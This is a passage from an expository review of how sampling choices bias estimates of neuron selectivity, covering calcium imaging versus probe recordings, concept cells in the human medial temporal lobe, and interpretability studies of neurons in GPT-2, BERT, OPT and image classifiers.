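Imaging misses most small responses. In neurons that researchers recorded with a pipette and a microscope at the same time, about 75% of the tenth-of-a-second periods that contained spikes produced no detected calcium event. So the imaging results are not necessarily correct, even though a microscope can see quiet cells and the adjustments moved the probe data closer to the imaging results.

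The result also depends on the program that extracts the events. Siegle and colleagues compared the strict program used in their main analysis with a more permissive one. Both predicted the true firing rate about equally well, with average correlations of 0.48 and 0.50, but the strict program reported false events in 8% of the tenth-of-a-second periods and the permissive one in 21%. False events are small, but because they always add to a response, they build up over hundreds of presentations and make a neuron seem to respond to everything. One neuron's orientation selectivity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.91 with the strict program and 0.45 with the permissive one.

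Across 3,095 V1 neurons, the imaged neurons appeared less selective than the probe units when analysed with the permissive program, reversing the original difference. The program also raised the share of responsive neurons to or slightly above the probe level. Discarding small events moved both results back towards the original imaging figures, but no single cut-off matched the probe data on both measures. A researcher could therefore remove either gap by changing the setting, without learning which neurons respond.

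Imaging can also be contaminated by light from outside the neuron. The background brightens when nearby cells respond to their preferred stimuli, and a permissive program may count this light as the neuron's own activity. The strict program reduces this error.

A probe may also change the activity it records. Siegle and colleagues cite an experiment in which calcium levels around a newly inserted silicon probe stayed high for at least 30 minutes. If the neurons near a Neuropixels probe are unusually active, some of the extra responses could be real but caused by the probe.

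Siegle and colleagues conclude that probes likely overestimate the share of neurons that respond to visual stimuli. The evidence that probes overestimate this share is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of the error. Whether probes overestimate or underestimate selectivity depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A spike count describes a neuron's output to other cells, while calcium describes its internal state, and the two need not be equally selective.

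### How few neurons respond to a natural image

Calcium imaging also gave an unusually low estimate of how many V1 neurons respond to a natural image. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* imaged layer 2 of V1 in two awake macaques as they viewed 2,250 images. It counted a neuron as strongly active if its response was more than half of its largest response to any image. Each image strongly activated an average of 6.0 of 1,225 neurons in one monkey and 4.1 of 982 in the other, or about 0.5% in both.

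Spike recordings in ferrets appear to show a much denser code. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded 89 neurons under anaesthesia and found that half of them responded to more than 25% of the natural images. Only 12 (13%) responded to fewer than 5%. The species and the anaesthesia could explain some of the difference, but the definition of a response probably matters more.

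Suppose a neuron's responses to images follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The neuron responds to 25% of images if we count responses above 1.4, but to only 1.6% if we count responses above half its maximum, which would be about 8.3 across 2,250 images. The half-maximum measure also depends on how many images the experimenter shows, because a larger set is likely to produce a higher maximum. With 100 images, the 1.6% would be 7.5%.

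The macaque researchers describe their result as ten times sparser than earlier measurements implied. If those measurements used fewer images, some of the difference comes from the larger image set rather than better sampling of neurons. The calcium signal could also exaggerate the sparseness. If it grew with the square of the firing rate, the 1.6% in the example would fall to 0.3%. The researchers report that their indicator responds linearly between 10 and 150 spikes per second, so the distortion should be much smaller than this for strong responses.

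Another bias works in the opposite direction. The 1,225 neurons in the first monkey include only those with a significant response to at least some images. Counting the cells that never responded would reduce the share of active neurons below 0.5%.

The researchers also found that each neuron responded strongly to about 0.5% of images, and took this as evidence that population and lifetime sparseness go together. But in any dataset, the average percentage of neurons responding strongly to an image must equal the average percentage of images that a neuron responds strongly to, because both count the same responses. In the first monkey, 2,250 images with an average of 6.0 strong responses each give 13,500 strong responses. Divided among 1,225 neurons, that is about 11 images per neuron, which is again 0.49%.

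Weaker responses also carried information. The researchers trained a program to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen from the activity of its neurons. It was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% for guessing. Using only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it still reached 28% and 21%. But it needed the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey, and 30% in the other, to come within 1% of its full performance. If other brain areas can use those weaker responses, far more neurons help to represent an image than the 0.5% that respond strongly to it.

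## Concept cells in the human temporal lobe

An experimenter can show a macaque thousands of images, but a recording session with a human patient usually lasts about half an hour, enough for around 100. Some of the most selective neurons known were found in these short sessions. They are in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala, and the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex. People need this region to form lasting memories of facts and events. Most neurons there respond to none of the pictures in a session, and any estimate of the whole population's selectivity has to account for them.

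### Neurons that respond to one person

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In a morning screening session, each patient saw an average of 94 pictures of celebrities, landmark buildings, animals and objects, including some that the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The researchers quickly identified the pictures that had made at least one unit respond. In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of each person or object in those pictures, to test whether a unit responded to the person or object or only to one photograph.

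A unit counted as responsive if a picture evoked at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after it appeared, and this response exceeded the unit's average baseline by more than five standard deviations. In 21 testing sessions, 132 of 993 units (13%) responded to at least one picture. On average, those units responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

The researchers classed 51 of the 132 units as invariant, because each unit's responses to pictures of one person or thing stood out from its other responses more clearly than its responses to any of 99 random groups of pictures did. Of these, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods. One hippocampal unit responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, including those that showed her with the actor Brad Pitt. Eight units responded both to a person or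 object and to the written name of that person or object. Neuroscientists now call neurons of this kind concept cells.

The 13% figure is a poor estimate of how many cells would respond to an arbitrary set of pictures, because the researchers built the testing sessions around pictures that units had already responded to that day. The screening sessions give a fairer estimate.

### What 100 pictures can show about one cell

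A cell that responds to one of 100 pictures shown to a patient may also respond to many pictures that were not shown. At the 95% confidence level, one response in 100 is compatible with a cell that responds to up to 4.7% of all pictures. If the patient recognises 20,000 objects, the cell could respond to more than 900 of them.

Testing more pictures would narrow the range, but too slowly. To show that a cell responds to fewer than one picture in 1,000, an experimenter would have to present about 3,000 pictures and get no response to any of them. At the pace of the screening sessions, that would take 16 hours, and the electrode would have to stay beside the same cell throughout.

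Researchers can measure a very low average response rate by pooling data from many cells, even though no single cell's rate is known. Testing 1,000 cells with 100 pictures each gives 100,000 chances to observe a response.

### An estimate that assumes all cells are alike

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, pooled 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients to estimate the chance that a cell responds to a randomly chosen picture. They called this chance sparseness, but "response probability" is clearer.

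The researchers assumed that a cell either responds or does not, that responses are independent across pictures and cells, and that all recorded cells have the same response probability. They started by treating every response probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the data using Bayes' rule. For a single cell that responds to s of S pictures, the average estimate is (s + 1)/(S + 2). A cell that responds to none of 100 pictures therefore gets an estimate of about 1%, which is far too high if dozens of neighbouring cells also did not respond to those pictures. To avoid this, the researchers analysed all the cells in a session together.

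The average estimate of the response probability was 0.54%, and the most likely value was 0.23%. Lowering the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three raised the average to 1.2%, partly because more random fluctuations then counted as responses. Waydo and colleagues concluded that the probability most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If the medial temporal lobes contain a billion neurons, a typical picture would activate between two and five million of them, though Rey and colleagues later cited this estimate as fewer than a million. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

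Waydo and colleagues regarded these figures as upper bounds. The patients knew many of the people and places in the pictures, which may have made responses more likely. The researchers also attributed the shortfall in recorded neurons to silent cells, which would lower the true figure. Merging may explain some of the shortfall instead, but it would also make the estimate too high.

The estimate may also be biased downward, because some of the unresponsive cells it includes may have nothing to do with recognising objects. When the researchers left out half of the unresponsive units, the estimate rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

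The assumption that all cells are alike causes a bigger problem, which is visible in the researchers' own check of their model. For a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, a response probability of 0.54% predicts 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 pictures that evoke a response. The actual sessions averaged 7.9 responsive units and 16.4 such pictures. Waydo and colleagues thought the agreement was very good, but the model predicted twice as many responsive units as there were. Its prediction for the number of pictures was about right, so each responsive unit must have responded to at least two pictures on average, compared with a predicted 1.3. Some cells were evidently much more responsive than others.

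### A model with two groups of cells

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, allowed cells to differ. Suppose a cell responds to any given picture with probability α. The chance that it responds to a particular set of k pictures and ignores the other S − k is α^k (1 − α)^(S−k). There are C(S, k) ways to choose k pictures from S, so the chance of exactly k responses is

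P(k) = C(S, k) α^k (1 − α)^(S−k)

This is the binomial distribution. If a share f₁ of the cells has response probability α₁ and the remaining share f₂ has α₂, the chance that a randomly chosen cell gives k responses is a weighted sum of two binomials:

P(k) = f₁ C(S, k) α₁^k (1 − α₁)^(S−k) + f₂ C(S, k) α₂^k (1 − α₂)^(S−k)

Fitting this model requires only the number of cells that responded to no pictures, to one, to two and so on. Magyar and Collins read these counts from the graphs in a larger screening study, *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing* (Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues, 2008). That study recorded 3,278 units, 1,194 of them in the hippocampus, from 35 patients in 96 sessions averaging 97 pictures each.

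Magyar and Collins compared three versions of the model. In the simplest, every cell has a 0.26% chance of responding to a picture. The second has one group of cells that responds and another that never does. In the full version, 7% of cells respond to 2.6% of pictures and the other 93% respond to 0.1%. (Their detailed results give 6% and 94%, but a split of 6.5% and 93.5% best matches the total number of responses.) The table shows roughly how many hippocampal units each version predicts.

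| Pictures that drove the unit | Units observed | One group | Active and silent groups | Two active groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 925 | 1,019 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 113 | 236 | 89 | 115 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 26 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 22 | 18 |
| 4 | 7 | <1 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 8 | <1 | 2 | 9 |

A single group cannot produce both the many units with no response and the 15 units with four or more. Raising α gives more units with several responses but too few with none, and lowering it does the opposite. Adding a silent group accounts for the unresponsive units. But the active group must then account for both the 113 units with one response and those with several, and it produces too few with one and too many with two.

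The model with two active groups fits well. Magyar and Collins measured the misfit with χ², which should be around 2 to 4 here if a model is correct. It was 510 for the model with one group, 20 for the model with a silent group, and 2.3 for the model with two active groups.

The estimate of 0.1% for the larger group comes mainly from the 113 units that responded to only one picture. About 17 of these should belong to the more responsive group, which leaves 96 in the larger group. The larger group contains about 1,110 units, each tested with 97 pictures, so it had about 108,000 chances to respond. Ninety-six responses in 108,000 chances is 0.09%, and including the few units in this group that responded twice raises the estimate to 0.1%.

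### How responsive cells misrepresent the rest

If an experimenter tests a population like this one with 100 pictures, a cell in the more responsive group has a 93% chance of responding at least once (1 − 0.974^100), and a cell in the less responsive group has a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100).

| Response probability | Share of all cells | Chance of at least one response | Share of responsive cells |
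|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 7% | 93% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% | 58% |

About 15% of all cells respond to at least one picture. The more responsive group makes up 7% of all cells but 42% of the responsive ones. Responsive cells respond to an average of 1.8% of the pictures, compared with 0.28% for all cells. Reporting only the responsive cells therefore makes the average 6.5 times too high.

Part of this error comes from luck. A cell with a 0.1% chance of responding to any given picture, which happens to respond to one of the 100 shown, appears to respond to 1% of pictures. If the same responsive cells were tested with 100 new pictures, they would respond to about 1.2% of them on average instead of 1.8%, and more than half of the cells would not respond to any.

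The number of pictures a cell responds to also indicates which group it probably belongs to. Of the cells that respond to exactly one picture, 86% come from the larger, less responsive group, while 92% of those that respond to two or more come from the smaller group. A researcher who studies only cells with several responses, perhaps because they provide more data to analyse, would therefore miss almost all of the larger group, which makes up 93% of the population.

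Almost all the cells that never respond also belong to the larger group. Their lack of response is weak evidence that they have no preferred picture, since a cell that responds to one picture in 1,000 would respond to none of a set of 100 about 90% of the time. But the model cannot establish that every one of them has a preferred picture, because the predicted counts would hardly change if half the larger group never responded to anything and the other half responded to 0.2% of pictures.

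### Whether there are really two groups

The fit is also acceptable in the entorhinal cortex, where the groups respond to 3.2% and 0.05% of pictures. It is worse in the amygdala (χ² = 14) and worst in the parahippocampal cortex (χ² = 20). There, 15 of the 49 responsive units responded to six or more pictures. Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2017), in *Scene-selective coding*, found a cluster of parahippocampal units that prefer scenes, and a less sparse code there than elsewhere in the medial temporal lobe. Cells that respond to many different scenes would explain why a group with one fixed response probability does not fit.

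Some recorded units contain more than one neuron, and correcting for this strengthens the conclusion. Magyar and Collins refitted the model assuming that 34% of units contain one neuron and the rest contain two, and that a two-neuron unit responds if either neuron does. After the correction, 4% of hippocampal neurons respond to 2.4% of pictures, and the other 96% respond to 0.06%. Some units probably contain more than two neurons, in which case the 4% and 0.06% figures are still too high.

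Silent neurons that never form a unit would have a similar effect. If the true number of neurons is K times the number recorded, and all the missing ones are silent, then the share of more responsive cells and the average response probability of the larger group each fall by a factor of K. The response probability of the more responsive cells stays at about 2.6%, because it depends on the counts of cells that respond to two pictures, three pictures and so on, which exclude silent cells. Magyar and Collins mention that K might be as high as ten, but that would require silence to explain nearly all of the shortfall in recorded neurons.

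False alarms are a more serious problem for the larger group. If random fluctuations crossed the threshold once in every 1,000 presentations of a picture to a cell (counting the six repetitions as one presentation), cells that respond to nothing would look exactly like cells with a response probability of 0.1%. Magyar and Collins note that the model works only if false alarms are much rarer than real responses, but they could not measure the false-alarm rate because they had only the published counts. Some responses are certainly repeatable. Rey and colleagues describe a hippocampal unit that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal in a screening session and again five hours later. It is unclear how many of the units that responded to a single picture would do the same.

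Even if every response is real, the cells may not form two distinct groups. The gamma-Poisson distribution, which describes how unevenly place fields are shared among rodent hippocampal cells, also fits the human data. It has two free parameters, one fewer than the model with two active groups. When these are fitted to the average number of responses and the share of unresponsive units in the hippocampus, the distribution predicts 107 units with one response, 37 with two, 16 with three, seven with four and seven with more. Its χ² is 1.8, slightly better than the 2.3 for the two-group model. It also fits better than the two-group model in the amygdala and parahippocampal cortex, but worse in the entorhinal cortex.

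In both the two-group model and the gamma-Poisson model, the most responsive tenth of hippocampal cells supply about two-thirds of the responses. But a typical cell responds to one picture in 1,000 in the two-group model and to about one in 5,000 in the gamma-Poisson model. The data cannot distinguish between these rates, because at either rate a cell will usually respond to none of the 97 pictures.

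Magyar and Collins claim less than their paper's title suggests. They say that the data cannot separate groups with similar response probabilities, and that the 0.1% is an average over cells that may differ. They also doubt that their two groups correspond to two anatomical types. A cell that rarely responds to famous people might respond more often to musical tunes, so the groups could reflect the choice of stimuli.

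The binomial also assumes that a cell's responses to different pictures are independent, which is often false for real cells. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* describes neurons that respond to several associated pictures out of about 100. If a set contains pictures of two actors from the same television series, a cell that responds to one is more likely to respond to the other. Even if all cells were equally responsive overall, this clustering would produce more cells with several responses, and more with none, than a single binomial predicts.

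An experimenter could test this by showing the same cells a second, unrelated set of pictures. If some cells are much more responsive than others, about half of those that responded to the first set should respond to the second. If all cells are equally responsive and their responses only come in clusters, about 15% should.

Differences between sessions may also add to the spread. Waydo and colleagues' estimates for individual sessions peaked at values from 0.16% to 1.64%. Some of that range is sampling error, but patients may also have differed in how familiar they were with the pictures or in where their electrodes lay. Magyar and Collins pooled the patients, so their model treats any such difference as a difference between cells.

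### Later recordings with the same pictures for every patient

A larger dataset supports the general pattern. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients. Every patient saw the same 100 images, ten from each of ten categories such as birds, clothes and musical instruments. Of these units, 785 (16%) responded to at least one image, close to the 15% that the two-group model predicts for the hippocampus.

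Of the responsive hippocampal units, 57% responded to exactly one image, while the two-group model predicts 64%. The choice of images may explain the difference. The set contained ten images from each category, and units that responded to several images often responded to members of the same category. In the entorhinal cortex, 54% of responsive units responded to exactly one image, the same share as in the 2008 data.

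Reber and colleagues also analysed the units that passed no test of responsiveness. They represented each image by the pattern of firing across all the units, and found that images from the same category produced more similar patterns than images from different categories. This held even with only the unresponsive units. A single unit's firing rate might change too little to cross the threshold, but together these small changes carried information about the category. The researchers warn that earlier studies selected units with strict criteria, which may have made all-or-none responses look more common than they are.

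The share of cells counted as selective can change greatly with the criterion. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* classed 45% of hippocampal units as selective because they responded significantly more strongly to one image than to the others in the experiment. This figure measures preference within that set of images, not the share of cells that respond strongly to one image and to nothing else.

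*Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* looks for sparse responses without first selecting responsive cells. It compares the whole distribution of spike counts for repeated words with the distribution for new ones. If a few neurons respond strongly to a few repeated words, the distribution for repeated words should have a longer upper tail, even if its average hardly changes. The analysis includes every recorded neuron, but it still misses neurons that were never isolated as units.

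### Why the Treves–Rolls measure gives a different answer

Edmund Rolls and Alessandro Treves reported an average sparseness *a* of 0.34 for macaque hippocampal cells that respond to where the animal is looking. If *a* were the share of stimuli that drive a cell, that share would be more than 100 times the human average of 0.28%. The species and the choice of cells may explain some of the gap, but Magyar and Collins argue that *a* and the response probability also measure different things.

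The two agree for a cell that is always either silent or firing at one fixed rate, but they can differ widely if the cell has any background activity. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes per second for one picture in 100. If it is silent for the other 99, *a* is 0.01. If it fires one spike per second for each of the others, *a* is 0.60, although the experimenter can still easily identify the preferred picture.

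Making the cell more selective can even raise *a*, when it should lower it. If the same cell responded to only one picture in 1,000 and kept its background rate of one spike per second, *a* would rise to 0.93. The rare strong response would barely affect the average, so *a* would mainly measure how even the background rates are. Magyar and Collins show that, as strong responses become very rare, *a* approaches 1/(1 + (SD/mean)²), where the mean and standard deviation (SD) are for the background rates alone.

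Averaging *a* over cells can hide further differences. According to Magyar and Collins, the values for human neurons in Ison, Mormann and colleagues (2011), *Selectivity of pyramidal cells and interneurons in the human medial temporal lobe*, are most often below 0.1, with a second peak near 1 from probable inhibitory cells. An average of these values describes few of the neurons.

The two measures should largely agree for very quiet cells. The Jennifer Aniston unit fired an average of 0.02 spikes in the 0.7 seconds before a picture appeared, so background activity would have little effect on *a*. The disagreement matters more for cells that fire steadily. A threshold is also less natural for these cells, because a small fluctuation above a high background may mean nothing.

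Magyar and Collins conclude that the thresholded measure is the more relevant one for concept cells. Their argument is convincing for measuring how often a cell responds strongly, but weaker for estimating how many cells help represent a concept, because Reber and colleagues found that responses below the threshold also carry information.

### Whether concept cells are grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that represents a single person or thing, such as one's grandmother. *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts how science writers linked the idea to the Jennifer Aniston cell, although Quian Quiroga rejected the comparison. In 2005, he and his colleagues gave three reasons against it: some units responded to more than one person or object, the experiment covered only a tiny share of possible stimuli, and if each cell responded to only one concept, the researchers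 would have been very lucky to find it so quickly.

The last reason can be quantified. If each cell represented just one of 20,000 objects, chosen at random, recording 42 units while showing 88 pictures would find a responsive unit in about one session in five. The sessions that Waydo and colleagues analysed averaged nearly eight responsive units. Choosing familiar pictures would improve the odds if the brain devotes more cells to familiar people, but it would have to improve them about 40-fold to explain the difference.

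Rey and colleagues estimate that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 objects. They also describe cells that respond to related concepts, such as the Star Wars characters Luke Skywalker and Yoda. The Jennifer Aniston cell also later responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

A cell that responds to pictures of both Aniston and Kudrow could still be a grandmother cell that represents only Aniston, if Kudrow's picture made the patient think of Aniston. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations* tests this kind of explanation using response times. Neurons that responded to several associated pictures did so after an average of 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds in an earlier experiment in which a cue prompted patients to recall a picture. The patients had also seen about 100 pictures without being told to connect them. Recall may still explain some responses, but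 probably not most.

Magyar and Collins suggest that a cell might represent a memory, such as an episode of a television series, instead of a person. One picture could then activate several memories at once. They count individual memories as concepts. On this view, the probability that a cell responds is roughly the number of concepts active at once, times the number of concepts the cell represents, divided by the total number of concepts in the brain.

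The estimated number of concepts per cell depends heavily on how many concepts a person has. If a person has a million concepts and the typical response probability is 0.06%, the number of concepts active at once multiplied by the number each cell represents is about 600. For a cell to represent only one concept, a single picture would have to activate about 600 concepts together. If a person has 10,000 to 30,000 concepts and one is active at a time, the same probability gives six to 18 concepts per cell.

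Counting undetected silent cells would lower the average number of concepts per cell, but it would not make the recorded cells more selective. For example, a cell that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda responds to at least two concepts, regardless of how many silent cells the electrode missed.

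## Artificial neurons reported because their meaning is clear

Electrodes miss silent cells, but software can read every neuron in an artificial network. Any gap in the sample therefore comes from the researcher's choices about which neurons to describe, which inputs to run through the network and whether to count neurons that never activate.

### The best-explained neurons in GPT-2 XL

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They ran 60,000 random excerpts of text through it and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token (a word or part of a word). For each neuron, they gave GPT-4, a more capable model, the five excerpts with the highest activations and asked it for a short explanation of what the neuron responded to.

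They then tested the explanation by having GPT-4 use it to estimate how active the neuron would be on each token of some text, without access to the real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the score as the correlation between the estimated and real activations. An explanation that predicts the activations perfectly scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. At a score of 0.8, the estimates account for 64% of the variance in the neuron's activity on the test text.

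Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's summary of the same title says that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 explained many interesting neurons poorly.

Bills and colleagues scored every neuron and published the total, so their result is not a biased sample. A later writer would introduce bias by showing a dozen of the best neurons and letting readers assume the rest were similar. But one in 300 is not the share of neurons that have a clear meaning, because a neuron's score also depends on the quality of its explanation. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and OpenAI could raise the scores by asking it to think of counterexamples and revise. A low-scoring neuron might therefore pass a different test, just as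 a neuron in the brain that is unresponsive in one experiment might respond in another.

High scores can also mislead. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, but this kind of scoring may barely penalise it. Suppose the test text has 1,000 tokens, the feature is fully active on ten of them, and "stop" also appears twice in other contexts. The broad explanation would score 0.91, but it would score only 0.49 if "stop" appeared 30 times in other contexts. Text chosen because it strongly activates a neuron is likely to contain few of these counterexamples.

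*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the same GPT-2 XL explanations. The first checked whether a neuron activated on all text that referred to the concept in its explanation, and only on that text. The second checked whether the neuron had a causal role in how the model handled that concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations did poorly, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

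Another way to count meaningful neurons is to look for ones that recur in different models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Measured across 100 million tokens and against random baselines, only 1 to 5% of neurons had a counterpart in another model that activated on the same inputs. The researchers expected these neurons to be more likely than others to have a single meaning. The percentage is only a rough guide to how many neurons do, because a neuron with several meanings could also recur, and one with a single meaning could appear in only one model.

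### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Even if a researcher picks a neuron at random, the choice of inputs can make its meaning look clearer than it is. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They recorded one activation per neuron for each sentence and examined each neuron's top-activating examples, the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

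On Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they were statements about past events that began with a date. In the novels, they described characters handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only the Quora questions would probably have called it a song neuron. The text collection acts like a search stimulus in vision research.

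To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top-activating examples or random sentences. Some sets came from random directions, each a mixture of all 768 neurons in random proportions.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
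|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

People found patterns in the top examples for random mixtures as often as in those for real neurons. So a coherent set of top examples is not good evidence that a neuron has a meaning. It may show only that BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways. If we treat a sentence's 768 activations as coordinates, similar sentences lie close together, and the far end of almost any direction will contain a cluster of them. The four collections occupy different regions, so the cluster differs from one collection to the next.

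Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They describe the sample as 25 neurons, but 25 is also the sum of their counts for the four collections, the largest of which is eight. If the same neurons were counted in several collections, the study may have covered as few as eight, with about three sets of sentences each. In that case, nearly every collection suggested a new meaning, though the sample was small. The number of patterns also depended on the annotators' habits, since one found 0.56 per set and another found 1.6.

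### What top-activating examples leave out

A neuron's top ten sentences are 0.006% of the Quora collection, and they tend to be unusual. The 1% of Quora sentences that differed most from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places. One question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. These outliers do not explain the whole illusion, because it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

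Top examples can also hide most of what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron, in a collection of 100,000 sentences, has an activation of 10 on 20 sentences about chess and 6 on 2,000 about weather. All of its top ten examples will be about chess, yet the weather sentences supply 98% of its total activation. The half-maximum threshold in the macaque imaging study had a similar effect.

To examine the full range of a neuron's activation, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often each of 915 words or symbols appeared in each group. A count would rise or fall steadily across the five groups 1.7% of the time by chance. Within any one collection of sentences, 23 to 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, but only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four collections.

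If trends in the four collections were independent, only about 0.06% of pairs would agree across all four. Some BERT neurons therefore carry information that holds across different kinds of text. But the words with the steadiest trends were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", whose counts are also the least affected by chance. These trends are much weaker evidence of a clear meaning than ten questions about songs appear to be.

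Researchers can reduce the problem by testing explanations on a wider range of inputs. For each GPT-2 XL neuron, OpenAI released the top examples, random samples from several levels of activation, and a completely random sample. A more recent computer-vision paper, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), uses importance sampling, which chooses some inputs more often than others and then corrects for it. If one input is ten times as likely to be chosen as another, its rating counts a tenth as much. Raters can then see enough strongly activating inputs without those inputs dominating the score. The study used three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per explanation. The expected error in the estimated correlation between the explanation and the neuron's activity was still 20 to 25%.

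### Dead neurons in OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted the neurons that never activated in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A neuron in these models outputs either zero or a positive value, so inactivity is easy to define. They called a neuron dead if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of more than 20 million tokens.

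In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in roughly the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also activated least often.

The test data determine which neurons count as dead. By the reasoning used earlier for silent cells, a neuron that never activates on 20 million tokens could still, at the 95% confidence level, activate on up to about one token in 6.7 million, or about 150 times in a billion tokens. This limit assumes that activations occur at random. The data included Wikipedia, Reddit, code, legal texts and medical abstracts, but a neuron that responds only to a kind of text missing from the collection would never activate, however many tokens the researchers took from it.

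Whether a neuron activates can depend on a token's position as well as its content. While looking for dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some neurons that activated only on the first few tokens of a text. A researcher who skipped those tokens would classify these neurons as dead. Voita and colleagues accept that the neurons that never activated in their data may respond to patterns too rare to appear in it. The same uncertainty applies to dead latents in sparse autoencoders.

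Leaving out dead neurons makes neurons with a clear meaning look more common. Many of the active neurons in the first half of OPT respond only to particular words. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that each detect between one and five tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "school" and "Schools". Suppose that such detectors made up 6% of the active neurons in a layer and that 70% of the layer's neurons were dead. The detectors would then make up only 1.8% of the whole layer. The 6% figure would better describe the neurons that contribute to the model's output on the test text, because a neuron at zero adds nothing, while the 1.8% figure would better describe how the model uses its capacity.

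### Whether clear neurons matter more

Reporting the clearest neurons would be less of a problem if they did most of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in networks that classify images. They measured how selective each unit was for one class of image, such as dogs, by comparing its average activation for its preferred class with its average for all the others:

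selectivity index = (preferred mean − other mean) / (preferred mean + other mean)

The index is 0 if a unit's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if it activates for only one class. Morcos and colleagues then ablated each unit by fixing its activation at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed. In convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters, they treated all the activations from one filter as a single unit.

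In a network trained to classify handwritten digits, selectivity barely predicted a unit's importance (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. That negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. A larger network trained on ImageNet also depended no more on its selective units than on the others.

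A unit can have a clear meaning without being selective for a single class. One that responded equally to the fur of cats, deer, dogs and horses, and to nothing else in CIFAR-10, would be easy to describe but would have a class selectivity index of only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features like this.

Removing one unit at a time can also hide its importance. If several units carry the same information, the network can lose any one of them without much effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite work by Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed the weak results for single units but found that selectivity was beneficial when they removed many units together. They cite another study, by Zhou and colleagues, in which removing a selective unit reduced accuracy for particular classes, but gains in other classes often hid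 the loss. With 1,000 equally common classes, a drop from 80% to 30% accuracy in one class reduces overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by changing how networks learn. A network normally learns by reducing a measure of its classification errors. They added a term to this measure based on the average selectivity index, which let them reward or penalise selectivity throughout training. Penalising it improved accuracy by more than 2% in a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In a CIFAR-10 network, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. When they reduced it by a factor of about 20, accuracy fell by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network they tested less accurate.

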